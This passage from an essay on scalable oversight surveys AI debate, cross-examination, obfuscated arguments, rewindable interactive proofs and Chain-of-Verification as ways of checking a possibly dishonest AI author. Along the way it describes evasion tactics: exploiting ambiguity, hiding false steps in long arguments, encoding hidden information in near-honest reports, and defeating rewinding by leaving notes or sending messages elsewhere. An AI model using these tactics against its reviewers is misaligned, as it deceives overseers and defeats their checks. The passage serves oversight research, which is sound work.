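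An author who remembers the earlier questions can fit each answer to the latest question, either deliberately or just by defending whatever the reviewer is attacking. Zhang and colleagues' bounds hold even against such an author, but only if every check has a known chance of exposing a false claim.

A model's memory is easier to control than a person's. A reviewer can save the model's state, ask a question, and then restore the saved state, so that the model answers the next question without having seen the last one.

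### Questions to an earlier copy

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people standing in for future AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem defended different answers, one of them wrong, and a judge who didn't understand the problem had to choose. The aim was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking a new one.

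The researchers then made the debaters narrow their dispute, round by round, to one small claim for the judge to decide. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, which left many claims ambiguous. The dishonest debater could then choose whichever meaning suited the current challenge. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" sometimes meant the ice alone and sometimes the ice and the air.

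Their simplest example is about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but 5 is counted twice in the total. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second group contains only 7. The debater therefore needs "between" to include 5 when the opponent attacks the second count, and to exclude 5 when the opponent attacks the addition.

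Cross-examination takes away this choice. The opponent questions a copy of the debater from the moment the debater made the claim, so the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack. In the example, the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the opponent attacks the count. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have attacked the addition. The opponent can also ask the same question about ten times and choose which exchange the judge reads, so a debater who answers inconsistently risks exposure.

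Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed approximations. In one, when an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters go back to the round it concerns, settle the answer and replay the debate from there. In another, each debater has a partner who waits outside. When one debater challenges the other's answer, the other's partner reads the record up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. The challenger wins if the challenger's partner can tell which answer came from the debater and which from the person outside. The researchers hadn't tested this version, and a commenter pointed out that a team about to lose could issue a challenge just for the 50% chance of guessing right. When a document has two authors, a reviewer could more simply ask each of them separately what an unclear phrase means.

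The evidence for cross-examination is informal. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples but gave no accuracy figures. They also proved that it lets debate settle harder problems, but the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant, but the opponent still has to know which part of the argument is false. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often keep the opponent from knowing this by using an "obfuscated argument", a long argument containing a few false steps whose location neither side knows.

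They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors nobody knows. An honest debater can prove that the factors exist with a test that doesn't find them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater means the same thing every time.

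Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than proving they exist. But they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they had studied. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the claim is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After ten such claims in defence of a wrong answer, about five are likely to be false, and the debater doesn't know which ones.

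Random checks are as unlikely to find one false step in a long argument as one conflict in a long schedule. A sound argument of the same length would pass those checks too, so the judge can hardly tell it from a flawed one. Writing out the whole argument may not be possible either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

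Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for us to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. The same is true of a large program by an honest author, who can answer every question consistently even though one part of the program is wrong.

An author who has to be accurate can still choose between acceptable answers. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a mathematical model of debate in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities. The opponent can dispute a report successfully only if it is far enough from the truth. By shifting each report slightly, the debater can give the judge information about an unrelated matter and still usually win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest looking for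 small discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which would limit this strategy but not every other strategy. In an ordinary review, an author could similarly answer truthfully but always choose details that flatter the work.

### Restoring the author's saved state

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose the rewindable interactive proof, which needs no opponent. The reviewer restores the author's saved state before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. Computer scientists have long achieved a similar effect in theory by questioning several authors who can't communicate, as police do when they interview suspects in separate rooms.

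The design is for computations that consult an oracle. An oracle is a source of yes-or-no answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as a human expert or a database. Its answer to a question must not depend on what it was asked before. For example, a model might read hundreds of pages of company records and report which laws the company had broken. An expert could check every relevant passage, but that would be very expensive.

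The computation must also be robust, as in Chen and colleagues' work. Guan and colleagues use ε for the fraction of the oracle's answers that can be wrong without changing the result for a given input.

The review then has four main steps:

1. The author runs the computation and records every oracle answer and every intermediate result. It then encodes the record so that changing one entry would change many parts of the encoded version.
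2. The reviewer saves the author's state. The encoded record stays with the author because it is too long to send.
3. The reviewer asks for a few parts of the encoded record, restoring the saved state before each request. With these and some further messages from the author, the reviewer checks that the claimed result follows from the recorded oracle answers.
4. The reviewer picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers the author's recorded answers to them, and puts the same questions to the real oracle.

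The encoding in step 1 makes a single false step in a long calculation likely to show up even if the reviewer reads only a few parts. It can't do the same for a false oracle answer. Nobody can see inside the oracle, so the only way to discover that a recorded answer is false is to ask the oracle that question. This is why the method needs robustness.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the author claims a wrong result. Step 3 requires the claimed result to follow from the recorded answers, so more than 10% of those answers must be false. As with the conference schedule, 29 random checks would have less than a 5% chance of missing every false answer, however many questions the computation involves.

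Without the saved state, an author could give true answers to the 29 sampled questions and use false ones when the reviewer checked the result. Restoring the state ties both sets of answers to a single record. An author could also commit to a record by first publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, but such fingerprints are secure only under unproven assumptions and take time to produce. When Guan and colleagues replaced the fingerprints in a leading proof system with rewinding, the author's work took roughly half as long. Part of the speedup came from lower security settings, which are acceptable because a cheating author gets only one attempt per review.

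The main theorem applies to any robust computation written as a circuit, a fixed network of simple logical steps and short oracle questions. The reviewer first processes the circuit's description, which takes about as long as running the circuit but only has to be done once. After that, an honest author with a correct result always convinces the reviewer, while an author with a wrong result succeeds at most a third of the time, however powerful that author is.

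The reviewer's work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, and hardly on the length of the computation. The number of questions for the oracle grows with 1/ε. The author's work grows in proportion to the length of the computation, so an honest author doesn't need far more computing power than the task requires.

One wrong result in three would be too many to accept, but the reviewer can return the author to the start and repeat the procedure. Three runs reduce the limit on wrong results to 1/27, or 3.7%. If ε is 0.1, each run asks the oracle 18 questions, so three runs take 54. That is more than the 29 in the simpler calculation because the theorem also allows for errors in the other steps.

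### The digit-recognition experiment

Guan and colleagues measured the computing resources the method needs, using images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a program trained to guess a digit from six visible pixels, which was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation ran this program on many random views of one image and checked whether it guessed a particular digit for most of them. The researchers used 50 images, with between 256 (2⁸) and about 67 million (2²⁶) views of each. They set the chance of accepting a wrong result at less than one in a trillion.

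| Oracle questions in the computation | Reviewer's oracle questions | Time to recompute | Reviewer's time, relative to recomputing | Author's time, relative to recomputing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 ms | 0.39 times | 59 times |
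| 67.1 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 times | 59 times |

(The figures are medians, and a few images had too few distinct views for the two largest sizes.)

The reviewer needed a median of about 76 oracle questions whatever the size of the computation, because roughly 30% of the oracle's answers always had to be wrong before the result could change. Checking became faster than recomputing when the computation contained about seven million oracle questions. At 67 million, checking took about an eighth as long as recomputing.

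The oracle in this test was unrealistically fast because the researchers had computed its answers in advance, so each one took less than a billionth of a second to look up. If every answer required a large model or a human expert, checking would be worthwhile for much smaller computations.

The reviewer didn't need an author for this task. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views and asking the oracle directly. The method is useful when a computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, but the experiment included neither. The researchers also selected images for which the result was fairly robust. The author was an ordinary program that followed the protocol, and the published timings come from honest runs, so only the proof supports the claim that the method protects against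 dishonest authors.

### Less control over the author, more work for the reviewer

Three months earlier, Chen and colleagues had shown how to check robust computations without rewinding. Unlike debate, neither method needs a truthful second model. Without rewinding, though, the reviewer needs another way to stop the author from fitting one answer to another.

In one of their methods, the author first sends short checksums of its oracle answers. The author can lie about which question it asked the oracle as well as about the answer, so the reviewer then works backwards through the computation. If a question depended on earlier answers, the reviewer has to check those too. Another method uses cryptography to avoid most of this work, but it is secure only against authors with limited computing power.

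In the table, *n* and *m* are the lengths of the input and output, ℓ is the number of oracle questions in the computation, and *D* is the length of its longest chain of steps. The number of levels, *d*, is how many oracle questions can depend on one another in a row. The formulas leave out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Method | Reviewer's time | Reviewer's oracle questions | What the author must lack |
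|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, checksums | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *d*/ε | Nothing |
| Chen and colleagues, cryptography | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε | Enough computing power to break the cryptography |
| Guan and colleagues | *n* + *m* + 1/ε, after the one-time preparation | 1/ε | Any memory that survives rewinding |

For example, a computation might ask a million oracle questions in three levels, with a longest chain of 20 steps and an ε of 0.1. The main term for the checksum method is then 3 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 20, or six million units of work. For rewinding, it is 1/ε, or ten, plus the lengths of the input and output. The gap in oracle questions is much smaller, with 30 for the checksum method and 10 for rewinding. If the oracle is an expert who charges by the hour and computing is cheap, the checksum method could still save nearly as much money as rewinding. It would also work when the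 author runs on a machine that the reviewer doesn't control.

### What rewinding requires

The guarantee fails if the author can store information anywhere the reviewer doesn't restore. A coding agent that can write files could leave itself a note about the last question. Restoring the agent's whole virtual machine would remove the note, but not a message the agent had sent to another computer. The saved state also has to include the source of any random choices the author makes, or the author could give different answers from the same starting point. For a language model with no tools or outside memory, a reviewer can approximate rewinding by resending the conversation up to the chosen point. Guan and colleagues don't count the work of saving and restoring, although copying a large model's state before every question would take time.

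Many verdicts that reviewers care about, such as "this program has no security holes", are no more robust than "no conflicts" was for the schedule. Rewinding stops the author from adapting to the sample, but it doesn't make the sample more likely to include a rare error.

Somebody also has to turn the task into a circuit. For the company records, this means deciding in advance which questions to ask the expert and how to combine the answers into a verdict on each law. The protocol can then confirm that the model followed this procedure, but not that the procedure was good. It also treats the expert's answers as correct. A real expert might answer the same question differently when tired, while the theory assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer.

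Most code review has no such procedure. A reviewer who asks whether a program suits its users is partly trying to find out which questions matter.

### Asking each question separately

Even without a circuit or a proof, a reviewer can ask questions separately. Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 prompting method, does this when a language model checks its own work. The model drafts an answer and writes questions that test the facts in it. In the strictest version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft, so it can't copy a mistake from the draft into the answer meant to check it. It then uses those answers to revise the draft.

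A model that can't see the draft can give a second opinion on the facts, but it can't explain what the draft meant because it has no record of writing it. Cross-examination needs a copy of the original session with the draft but not the later questions. If a draft says that a drug is "safe for adults", a fresh session can check the evidence on the drug, but only a copy of the original session can be held to a definition of "safe".

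Separate answers can also agree and be wrong. Copies of one model share its gaps in knowledge, just as the reviewers in Song's experiment tended to miss the same errors. Disagreement is easier to use, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. But the conflict may come from a vague question rather than evasion.

If the developer at the start had been a language model, the reviewer could have saved the session just after the model claimed that "the input is validated". The reviewer could then have asked one copy whether the function rejects negative numbers, and another whether the calling code does. If the first copy said the calling code handles them and the second said the function does, the reviewer would have found the conflict. If both named the calling code, the reviewer would have known where to look for the check, but would still have had to read the code to see whether it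 was there.
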